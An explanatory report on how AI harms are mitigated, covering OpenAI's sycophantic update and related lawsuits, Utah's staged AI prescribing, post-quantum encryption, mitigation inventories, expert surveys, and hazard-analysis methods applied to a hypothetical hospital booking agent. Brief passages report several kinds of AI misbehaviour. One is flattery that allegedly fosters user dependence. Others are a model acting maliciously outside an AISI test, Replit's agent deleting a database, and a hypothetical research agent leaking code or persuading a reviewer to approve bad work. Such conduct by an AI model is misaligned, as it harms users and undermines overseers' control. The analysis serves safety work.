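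Adults had to wait for a similar measure. In August 2025, OpenAI posted that it was considering letting people choose a trusted contact for it to reach in a crisis. Six months later, it had not yet released the feature, but wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was coming "soon". OpenAI may have needed the time to work out how to avoid false alarms and protect people's privacy.

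In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also accuse the company of using flattery to make people dependent on the chatbot, and allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had given it reason to know about the dangers. Florida had already sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing a claim from OpenAI's page about parental controls. These are allegations, but the lawsuits could make public internal documents showing who had considered which measures.

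### Who writes the record

Much of the evidence about AI incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update was unusually frank, but it omitted some important facts that the New York Times later reported. It did not mention that a competitor already had a test for sycophancy, or that the version OpenAI restored, which it described as more balanced, was also too sycophantic.

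A company's incentives also depend on its audience. Customers may be reassured that a safety measure was already in progress, but in court the same statement suggests that the company knew about the danger and acted slowly. The people suing have the opposite incentive, and their lawyers choose which messages and memos to quote. The most informative statements are therefore admissions that hurt the speaker's own case, such as OpenAI's about its testers.

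When a company prevents a harm, there is usually no public record of it. OpenAI checks whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create biological weapons, and hires outsiders to look for other dangers. If one of these checks led OpenAI to fix a model before release, few people outside the company would hear about it.

Published reports of near misses fill a small part of this gap. In July 2026, an Anthropic model behaved maliciously towards people outside a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

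Measures taken before harm occurs are easier to find when a government or standards body is involved, because these bodies usually publish their decisions. Examples include Utah's rules for AI prescriptions and the new encryption standards.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne medicine in Utah without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients photograph their face and answer questions about their health, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. Doctors supervise it less closely as it treats more people, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026):

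- For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them.
- After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

This approach, called staged deployment, rarely appears in published lists of AI mitigations. It limits how many people a bad system can hurt before someone notices the problem. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, and doctors recognised every mistake they saw, they would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients, and a more than 99% chance among the first 500.

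Rarer mistakes could easily slip through. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the doctors would have only a 39% chance of seeing one in the first 500. If they then checked a random 10%, they would find on average one mistake per 10,000 prescriptions, out of about ten the AI had made. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have caught some of these problems. The state also requires the company to report any harm to a patient within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

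Utah and Nolla considered and adopted the staged reviews before any known harm from the pilot. But this is only modest evidence of foresight, because Utah set aside the usual rule that a licensed professional must write every prescription, and the stages slowly remove that existing safeguard. The state also chose a product with little potential for harm, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

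Criticism of an earlier pilot may also have helped. Utah had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and warned that the programme put residents at risk. Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla then met the board before starting, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the company's reviews. Here a complaint seems to have been enough to improve the process, without a patient being injured first.

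Some experts think Utah is still being too permissive. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the Doctronic pilot part of "a flawed regulatory playbook". Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that there were no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic's system after it came into use. But tighter rules could leave some people without treatment, since Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

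Utah could require Nolla to take precautions because the company could not legally offer its product until the state agreed to waive the usual rules. A 2024 law allows such agreements for tests of AI services, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release its sycophantic update, so delaying it for more tests would have had only disadvantages for the company in the short run.

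### Replacing encryption before it fails

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards for *post-quantum cryptography* in August 2024. Nobody had yet built a quantum computer powerful enough to be a threat, which is why AI Impacts had listed this work among its possible examples of early action.

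AI then made the replacement more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards, so a replacement had been ready for more than two years.

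It was partly luck that the new standards protect against other dangers too, since their designers were mainly worried about quantum computers. A reactor's containment building also turned out to protect against more than the main danger its designers had in mind.

Many organisations had been slow to switch. The US government had aimed to finish most of its own switch by 2035. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, had not finished switching either, and brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

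Where governments and large technology companies had postponed the switch, it was almost certainly an unadopted mitigation, because the standards were public and security agencies had been recommending them for years. Many small businesses have probably never thought about their encryption, so for them the switch was an unconsidered mitigation, although they mostly depend on suppliers who should have considered it for them.

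A simple rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to judge whether the delay was reasonable. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the switch will take, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. An organisation is already too late if

$$x+y>z.$$

The secrecy period matters because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to switch to new encryption, it should start 25 years before the old encryption fails. A shop that only needs to protect a payment for a few days can wait much longer.

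Switching early also has risks, because people have had less time to find flaws in new algorithms. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the candidates for the new standards, in about an hour. An organisation that had relied on it alone would have been worse off than one that had not switched. However, organisations can use an old and a new algorithm together, so an attacker has to break both. Some browsers and large websites had already done this.

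Organisations that waited were mostly guessing when a powerful quantum computer would arrive. Their estimate of *z* should also have allowed for a person or an AI model finding a mathematical shortcut that breaks the old encryption on ordinary computers. Suppose they put the chance of a working quantum computer at 2% a year and the chance of such a shortcut at 1% a year. The chance that the old encryption fails within ten years is then 18% from the quantum computer alone, but 26% from the two together.

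## Inventories and expert surveys of AI mitigations

One way to search for overlooked AI mitigations is to pool published proposals and see which kinds of measure rarely appear. Psychologists at the University of Oklahoma similarly pooled students' ideas about parking to find out what each student had missed.

However, a count of proposals shows only how often people mention a measure, which may have little to do with how many companies adopt it or how well it works. A measure may be missing from the lists because nobody has thought of it, or because everyone already uses it and sees no need to recommend it.

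### The MIT inventory

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), several of them at MIT, listed all 831 mitigations they found in 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents included government guidance, academic reports, a draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act and a California bill.

They sorted these into 23 kinds, which they grouped into four categories. Day-to-day operations, such as testing and monitoring, made up 36% of the entries, companies' internal governance 30%, openness to outsiders 21%, and technical safeguards only 12%. Sixteen entries, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category. The table shows the two most common kinds and the five that the study singles out as rare.

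| Kind of measure | Entries | Documents that mention it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Managing environmental impact | 11 | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 10 | 7 |
| Alignment methods | 9 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 3 |

Whistleblower protection looks less neglected if we count documents instead of entries, because more than half of the documents recommend it. A document can recommend it in one line, whereas testing an AI model involves many separate tasks, and the documents that mention testing average more than ten entries on it. Conflict-of-interest protections, which are meant to stop leaders from putting profit before safety, are more likely to be neglected, since only three documents mention them.

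Two documents also supply 45% of the entries, with 203 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and 170 from the British government. A topic that both skipped would look rare even if several other documents covered it. How the researchers divided mitigations into categories matters too, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges. Testing would have stood out much less if the researchers had counted outside audits, internal tests and rewards for reporting flaws separately.

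The inventory also omits what its sources omit. Most of the sources address companies that build or deploy the most advanced AI, and contain little about what regulators, customers or the public could do. Organisational conditions such as a good safety culture also tend to be missing, because they are hard to write down as actions. The inventory can't include measures that nobody has proposed, since even its rare entries, which most sources leave out, appear in at least one.

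#### Comparing the inventory with real responses

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, looked for gaps in the MIT inventory by comparing it with how people responded to AI incidents. They collected 9,705 news articles about incidents, of which 6,893 described a response. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses and gave them 23,994 labels. About 40% of the labels (9,629) were for kinds of response missing from the inventory.

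Some of these responses withdrew a product or restricted its use. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a mistake that made the airline liable for a US$482 refund. Other responses were lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and market bans. The omission of withdrawal is interesting because people often overlook solutions that remove something, as Adams and colleagues found in a study using Lego blocks.

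But the 40% figure overstates the gap. One of the 13 documents behind the inventory does recommend restricting what a model can do, so part of the gap is only a missing heading in the inventory. The new labels also include denying responsibility, which is not a mitigation. The researchers checked only 300 of the classified texts by hand, and their counts measure how often the press reported a response, not whether the response helped.

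### Whether companies have adopted the rare measures

Saeri and colleagues ask whether the measures that few documents mention are "merely uncommonly mentioned or in fact neglected". Answering this requires evidence about what companies and governments do. A larger project may eventually provide some of that evidence. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how researchers sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, actor, industry and legislative status, which separates proposals from laws.

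Alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend, are not neglected. The inventory has only nine entries for them, but companies routinely train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a practice Popchanovska and colleagues describe as widely adopted. They also cite studies arguing that this training may hide bad behaviour without removing it, and OpenAI's sycophantic update shows that training on users' ratings can make a model worse.

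Staged deployment is also in use, as in the Utah prescription pilot. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and publicly released a successor with more safeguards in June 2026.

#### Whistleblowers and audits

A California law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers at large AI developers since January 2026. It also requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

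Employees who have a legal right to speak up may still not feel safe using it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising it. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had no clear whistleblowing channel. The industry has therefore partly adopted whistleblower protection, and managers at companies without it have very probably heard of it.

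Independent audits show the opposite pattern from alignment. Testing and auditing is the most common kind of measure in the inventory, yet the index reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers to have these audits every year, starting in 2028. Even then, a company could release several models between audits. A search limited to rarely mentioned measures would miss this gap.

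Of the rare measures, conflict-of-interest protections seem the most neglected in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic scored a B for governance and accountability, and no other company scored above a C. These grades cover several things besides conflicts of interest, so they are only indirect evidence. Executives might also know of such protections and, understandably, not want them.

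#### Measures that companies dropped

Companies can also abandon a measure they once adopted. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of them made pausing depend on what their competitors did, so they may be willing to stop only if everyone else does. An inventory based on older documents would still list the original pledges.

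The index relies mostly on public information that the institute could not verify, and only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position more than a safety practice. Most of the indicators measure whether a company does something the experts consider sensible, not how much harm it prevents.

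### What experts expect to work

Researchers have had little direct evidence of which AI mitigations prevent harm, so they have asked experts. In an early survey in 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that "enterprise risk management" drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%. Yet all 13 documents in the later inventory recommend some form of risk management. A measure can evidently become popular before people agree on what it means, which makes it easy for companies to claim they have adopted it.

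In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that independent audits before release would be.

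Whistleblower protection also did well, at 66–75%, and 99% of the experts considered it technically feasible. Its few entries in the MIT inventory therefore don't mean that experts think little of it. However, with only 76 respondents, a gap of a few points between two measures means very little.

The experts surveyed had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it excludes most of the reasons why known measures go unadopted. The 99% is a judgement about technical feasibility and doesn't cover whether a legislature would pass the law. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so few of the answers came from people who would have to carry out the measures.

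This kind of survey is also a poor way to find mitigations that nobody has considered. Uuk and colleagues took their measures from existing literature, and favoured those that experts had already recommended or some companies already used. They then used a workshop to help cut the list from 37 measures to 27. The surveyed experts could rate only the measures on this list, and Fischhoff's experiments with fault trees suggest that they would not have noticed much of what was missing.

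#### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

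The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would, within five years, lead to a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming that organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks.

The experts then imagined that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was also 12% for environmental harm, and 11% each for inequality and unemployment and for the concentration of power. Those five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

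The remaining 12% could mean that important mitigations are still missing, or equally that the experts knew of stronger measures but didn't consider them pragmatic. The study described the scenario in one sentence, so experts may have had quite different measures in mind. The study had no questions about which measures would work or how difficult each risk would be to reduce.

One result suggests the scenario made some problems look easier than they are. The estimated risk from competition between developers and between countries fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. But competition is a major reason why companies don't take precautions, and the scenario assumed that organisations and governments would make the effort.

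The percentages need some caution. The $100 billion threshold is lower than it sounds, since the Fukushima accident, at about $190 billion, would have passed it. The experts may also have been more worried than most, because some volunteered for the study and each rated only the risks in their own field. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with good forecasting records did.

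The study is more useful on who should act. The experts thought that users and the public were most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing them. If the experts are right, better lists of measures will not be enough, because much of the harm falls on people other than the developers, who will therefore often have too little reason to use the measures.

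### Measures known to only one research community

Some measures that seem neglected are familiar to researchers in a neighbouring field. Research on AI ethics mostly concerns injustice and harm from systems already in use, while research on AI safety tries to anticipate the dangers of more capable ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers from two major conferences with 1,780 safety papers.

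Only the ethics papers discussed participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design it, or intersectional fairness, which concerns how a system treats people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Only the safety papers discussed monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they also contained almost all the work on tracing the circuits inside a model that produce its answers.

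A company could use ideas from both. For example, teenagers who had used ChatGPT in a crisis might have pointed out problems with OpenAI's alerts for parents that its engineers would miss. A team that read only safety research would have been less likely to find a method for involving these teenagers.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom discuss each other's ideas. Among the ethics papers, 75% never refer to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed over 95% of all the papers as disengaged, meaning they neither addressed the other field's arguments in depth nor combined the two fields' ideas.

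Some of this is ordinary specialisation, and the fields overlap on several measures, including audits and ways of teaching human preferences to AI systems. One of the two researchers classified the measures from titles and abstracts alone, so some papers may mention more measures than were counted. A company may also employ people from both fields, or use measures that neither field writes about.

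The separation can still do damage when a measure from one field creates a problem that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for making language models less toxic had also biased them against marginalised groups. A safety team that didn't know this literature could adopt such a method, see fewer toxic answers and conclude that it had worked.

Other problems get little attention in work that connects the fields. Of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its ideas with their own, only six discussed whether AI systems that are safe separately will be safe together. Two companies could each test their own AI agent thoroughly without testing how the agents interact.

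### Mitigations outside the developer's control

Many useful measures don't change an AI system, so they are easy to miss in an inventory based on advice to developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls these measures adaptation. The paper divides the path from an AI system to its worst effects into five steps and looks for ways to interrupt each one. The table applies this method to one of the paper's examples, a criminal using AI to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away access).

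| Step | What happens | A measure that could interrupt it | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing emails | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer |
| Diffusion | The model becomes widely available | Release it in stages | The developer |
| Use | A criminal writes to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Make staff contact details harder to find | The manufacturer |
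| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets into secret files | Train staff to spot phishing, and let very few people open those files | The manufacturer |
| Further impact | A foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon | Keep false documents among the real ones | The manufacturer |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures against the last three steps avoidance, defence and remedy. Their other examples include criminalising election interference, rerunning an election after proven manipulation, and giving hospitals backup power in case a cyberattack shuts down the grid. They offer the examples to help people think of options and do not claim that each one is worth adopting.

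They expect adaptation to become more important because measures that depend on developers will become less effective as more people can build powerful models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and people who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. An adaptation such as backup power for hospitals works no matter who built the AI, and it also helps during storms.

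Restrictions on a model can also block good uses. A filter that refuses questions about viruses may hinder medical students as well as terrorists. A country that can detect and contain outbreaks quickly has less need for the filter. But such adaptation often shifts the burden from the developer to everyone else. A developer that knows hospitals will protect themselves has less reason to make its product safe.

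Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why society may fail to adapt even when some people understand a risk. Others may not have heard of the right measure, institutions may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or countries may fail to cooperate. More publicity for the measure would do little to solve the last two problems. People widely understood the harm of smoking decades before protective measures were introduced.

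Some organisations have begun to look for such measures deliberately. IFP, an American think tank, invites proposals for projects that companies and markets won't deliver fast enough to prepare for advanced AI. Its suggestions include cheap ways to disinfect indoor air and a clearing house where AI companies and DNA sellers would pool weak warning signs of bioterrorism. A contributor to its first collection, in 2025, has won grants to explore founding a non-profit that would remove a common type of security flaw from open-source software.

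Good ideas also need people to turn them into laws and standards. In a review commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens judges neglect by funding rather than by mentions. Dickens estimates that work on getting safety measures adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians, receives less than 10% as much money as research. The estimate is rough, and Dickens, who favours a halt to frontier AI development, had no background in policy.

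A small budget is also weak evidence of neglect, because drafting a bill costs far less than running a research laboratory. But the low figure would make sense if funders assumed that a good measure gets adopted once it is published. Of the 13 documents in the MIT inventory, 12 recommend some form of testing or auditing, yet independent audits have progressed slowly, which suggests that publication often isn't enough.

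## Methods for finding missed mitigations and how they have been tested

Engineers and psychologists have developed several methods to help people think of measures that nobody has proposed for their own system. Nearly all of these methods produce longer lists of ideas, but it is harder to show that they lead to better measures.

A hypothetical hospital illustrates how the methods differ. It lets an AI agent book, move and cancel outpatient appointments directly in its records. The main danger is that a patient with suspected cancer loses an appointment, nobody notices, and doctors find the disease months late. The hospital has told the agent to take special care with urgent patients and backs up the records every night, but it hasn't looked for other precautions.

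### Checklists of categories

In 1973, William Haddon, a doctor who had led the US government's road safety agency, published a list of ten general strategies for reducing harm. He saw most injuries as the result of energy reaching people in amounts their bodies can't withstand, whether from a moving car or a hot stove. The strategies follow the energy's path, from never creating it to treating the injured. Most also make sense for hazards that don't involve energy. Someone using the list takes each strategy in turn and looks for a way to apply it.

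| Haddon's strategy | A measure for the hospital |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't create the hazard | Let the agent only suggest changes, which a clerk then makes |
| 2. Create less of it | Give the agent only routine check-ups |
| 3. Prevent its release | Require a clerk to approve every change |
| 4. Slow the release | Limit the agent to 20 changes an hour |
| 5. Separate the hazard from what it could harm, in time or space | Have the agent work on a copy of the records, and update the live ones overnight |
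| 6. Put a barrier between them | Block the agent from urgent patients' records |
| 7. Change the nature of the hazard | Replace deletion with a "cancelled" mark that staff can undo |
| 8. Strengthen what it could harm | Tell urgent patients when to expect an appointment and whom to call if they don't get one |
| 9. Counter the damage quickly | Alert staff when an urgent patient has no appointment |
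| 10. Repair the damage | Reserve slots for patients who have lost an appointment |

The *hierarchy of controls*, a standard tool in workplace safety, is a shorter list ranked by preference. Employers should first try to remove a hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then use engineering to keep people away from it, then change how people work, and only then rely on protective equipment. For the hospital, this list mostly repeats Haddon's but adds one idea under replacement, letting patients choose a slot through ordinary booking software.

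The order shows how weak the hospital's first precaution is. An instruction to be careful only changes how the agent should work, so it ranks below a block that the records system enforces. The Replit customer had only such an instruction to rely on when Replit's agent deleted a database.

But the order is a rule of thumb. Removing the hazard might mean going back to clerks who do everything by hand, and if they lose more urgent appointments than the agent would, patients will be worse off.

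The evidence for these checklists is indirect. In the University of Oklahoma's parking experiments, general hints helped students more than specific examples did, and Haddon's strategies are general hints. In the Lego experiment, a reminder about removing pieces helped, which supports putting removal first. However, none of these experiments used Haddon's list or the hierarchy, and nobody's safety was at stake.

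People using a checklist can also overlook what it leaves out, as the fault-tree experiments showed. Haddon's list has no category for who is responsible for the hazard or what they gain by ignoring it. A team that has filled in all ten rows could easily believe it has finished without considering either.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly for accidents in which every component works as its designers intended but the components interact badly. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which the hospital could follow like this:

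1. *Losses and hazards.* The team lists the outcomes it wants to avoid, such as harm from late treatment, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as an urgent patient without an appointment. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: every urgent patient must have an appointment within two weeks.
2. *Control structure.* The team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Doctors send referrals to the agent, the agent changes the records, the records system sends letters to patients, and clerks can overrule the agent.
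3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, the team considers four possibilities: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. *Loss scenarios.* The team looks for the causes of each unsafe action and writes safety requirements to prevent them.

For example, a command to cancel an appointment can go wrong in the first three ways. If the agent doesn't cancel when a doctor is ill, patients travel for nothing. If it cancels an appointment that somebody still needs, that person is treated late. If it cancels the old appointment before confirming a new one, another patient may take the last free slot. The fourth possibility doesn't apply because a cancellation happens in an instant, but it would apply to blocking out a doctor's holiday.

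The wrong order is the most interesting of these problems because nothing broke. The agent moved an appointment at a doctor's request, and the records system gave a free slot to the next person who wanted it. Requiring the agent to confirm the new appointment before it gives up the old one would fix this.

The team might find two further causes of a wrongly cancelled appointment. A doctor may have marked the referral as urgent in a system that the agent can't see, in which case the hospital should connect the agent to that system. Or the clerks may assume that the agent checks for urgency while the software team assumes that the clerks do. The hospital should then make one person responsible for the whole process and let that person pause the agent.

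Engineers often use an older method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, the team lists the ways each part or step could fail, scores each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. This is a good way to find a faulty backup, but a team that looks only for failed parts could miss an early cancellation, because no part failed.

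#### How well STPA works

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, STPA and FMEA, and ten minutes discussing it. The practitioners thought the methods could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, so they can't show whether either method finds better measures. An earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning.

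The interviews are more informative about what happens after somebody finds a problem. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and the people who assessed a risk did not always have the power to act on it. One ethics analyst pointed out that such work brings in no revenue and can delay a launch. A better search method won't help much in a company like this, because managers haven't adopted the measures they already know about and won't adopt the new ones either.

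People also favoured the kinds of solution they had trained in. Engineers leaned towards technical fixes, such as filters and new training data, while ethicists and social scientists preferred changes to policy, education or the way people use a product. The executives in Simon's study saw the same business case differently for a similar reason. A hospital that asks only its software team to do an STPA will probably get mostly software measures.

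Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. Mylius focused on one of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a bug, and others were human or organisational. For example, the agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve bad work, or security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers objected.

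Mylius argues that less structured methods could miss such causes, and points out that an existing safety argument for the same scenario did not explicitly include several of them. But that argument was a sketch, which its writers never meant to be complete. A fair comparison would require another team to spend the same amount of time on the scenario without STPA. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

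The most encouraging result comes from a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of the company's services. They concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though hindsight bias may have inflated that estimate. A stronger test would be to record the defects, leave some unfixed for a while, and count how many caused trouble, but few companies would agree to that.

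STPA takes a lot of work. Mylius numbers at least 24 commands in the research scenario, and considering four possibilities for each makes at least 96 cases before anyone looks for causes. Mylius suggests starting with the worst losses and having AI models do some of the analysis.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, gives Klein's steps. The team hears the plan, and the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person then writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

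Having people write alone first is sensible, since pooled individual lists did better than group discussion in one of the Oklahoma studies.

At the hospital, the leader might say that a year has passed and the hospital has withdrawn the agent because a patient died. A clerk writes that the agent made 300 changes a day, and the clerks who had to approve them stopped reading them because doing it properly, at a minute each, would have taken five hours. A nurse writes that one clinic kept its most urgent patients on a paper list, which the agent never saw. A manager writes that the hospital cut its booking staff when the agent seemed to work, so nobody could take over when it went wrong.

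These reasons lead to three new measures. The hospital could ask clerks to approve only unusual changes, copy the paper list into the records before the agent starts, and keep enough trained staff to manage without the agent. The first corrects a measure from Haddon's list, because having a clerk approve every change seemed safe before anyone considered how clerks would behave. A team without a clerk or a nurse might not have thought of any of these measures.

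#### The 30% figure

Klein cited one study in support of the premortem, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). They found that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons. But Klein wrote that the technique improved people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, a much stronger claim that other writers often repeat.

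A list that is 30% longer may improve the best option only slightly, even if the extra ideas are as good as the rest. In the simple search model, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding 13 measures instead of 10 raises the average value of the best one from 0.91 to 0.93. If the values follow an exponential distribution instead, that average rises by about 9%.

#### Confidence and action

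In a later experiment, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some students did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, while others used methods such as listing pros and cons or only cons. The premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

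Losing confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell how much confidence it deserved or whether the solutions justified the recovery in confidence.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to give a torpedo a fuse that would go off near a ship instead of on contact. A panel of senior academics rated the results without knowing which method each team had used.

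The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered creative and plausible, and they made more effective changes to the plan. They were also more likely to find a serious risk that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. The last result matters more than the number of reasons, because it is close to what an organisation wants from such a method.

Because each team had four to six people, the experiment had only about 20 teams, or ten for each method. Brainstorming is also easy to beat, so a more useful test would compare a 45-minute premortem with 45 minutes using Haddon's list.

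A premortem can also bring out measures that somebody already knows about but hasn't mentioned to the person in charge. In one of Klein's examples, a team was designing software for military planners. During the premortem, a previously silent participant pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it. This is a single success story from the method's main advocate, so it isn't strong evidence.

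### Where the methods overlap

The table shows what the hospital gets from each method if it uses them in this order.

| Method | Measures it adds | Measures it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Haddon's strategies | The ten listed above | None |
| Hierarchy of controls | Ordinary booking software instead of an agent | Suggestions only; blocked records; approval by clerks |
| STPA | Confirm the new appointment before cancelling the old one; show the agent changes in urgency; make one person responsible, with the power to pause the agent | Cancellations that staff can undo; an alert for urgent patients with no appointment |
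| Premortem | Approve only unusual changes; copy the paper list into the records; keep enough trained staff | The alert; one person responsible |

When several methods would have found the same measure, the first one used gets the credit. If the hospital had started with a premortem, the alert would have counted as a new idea from the premortem. The example also can't show how well each method works in practice, because a real team would miss some of these measures and find others.

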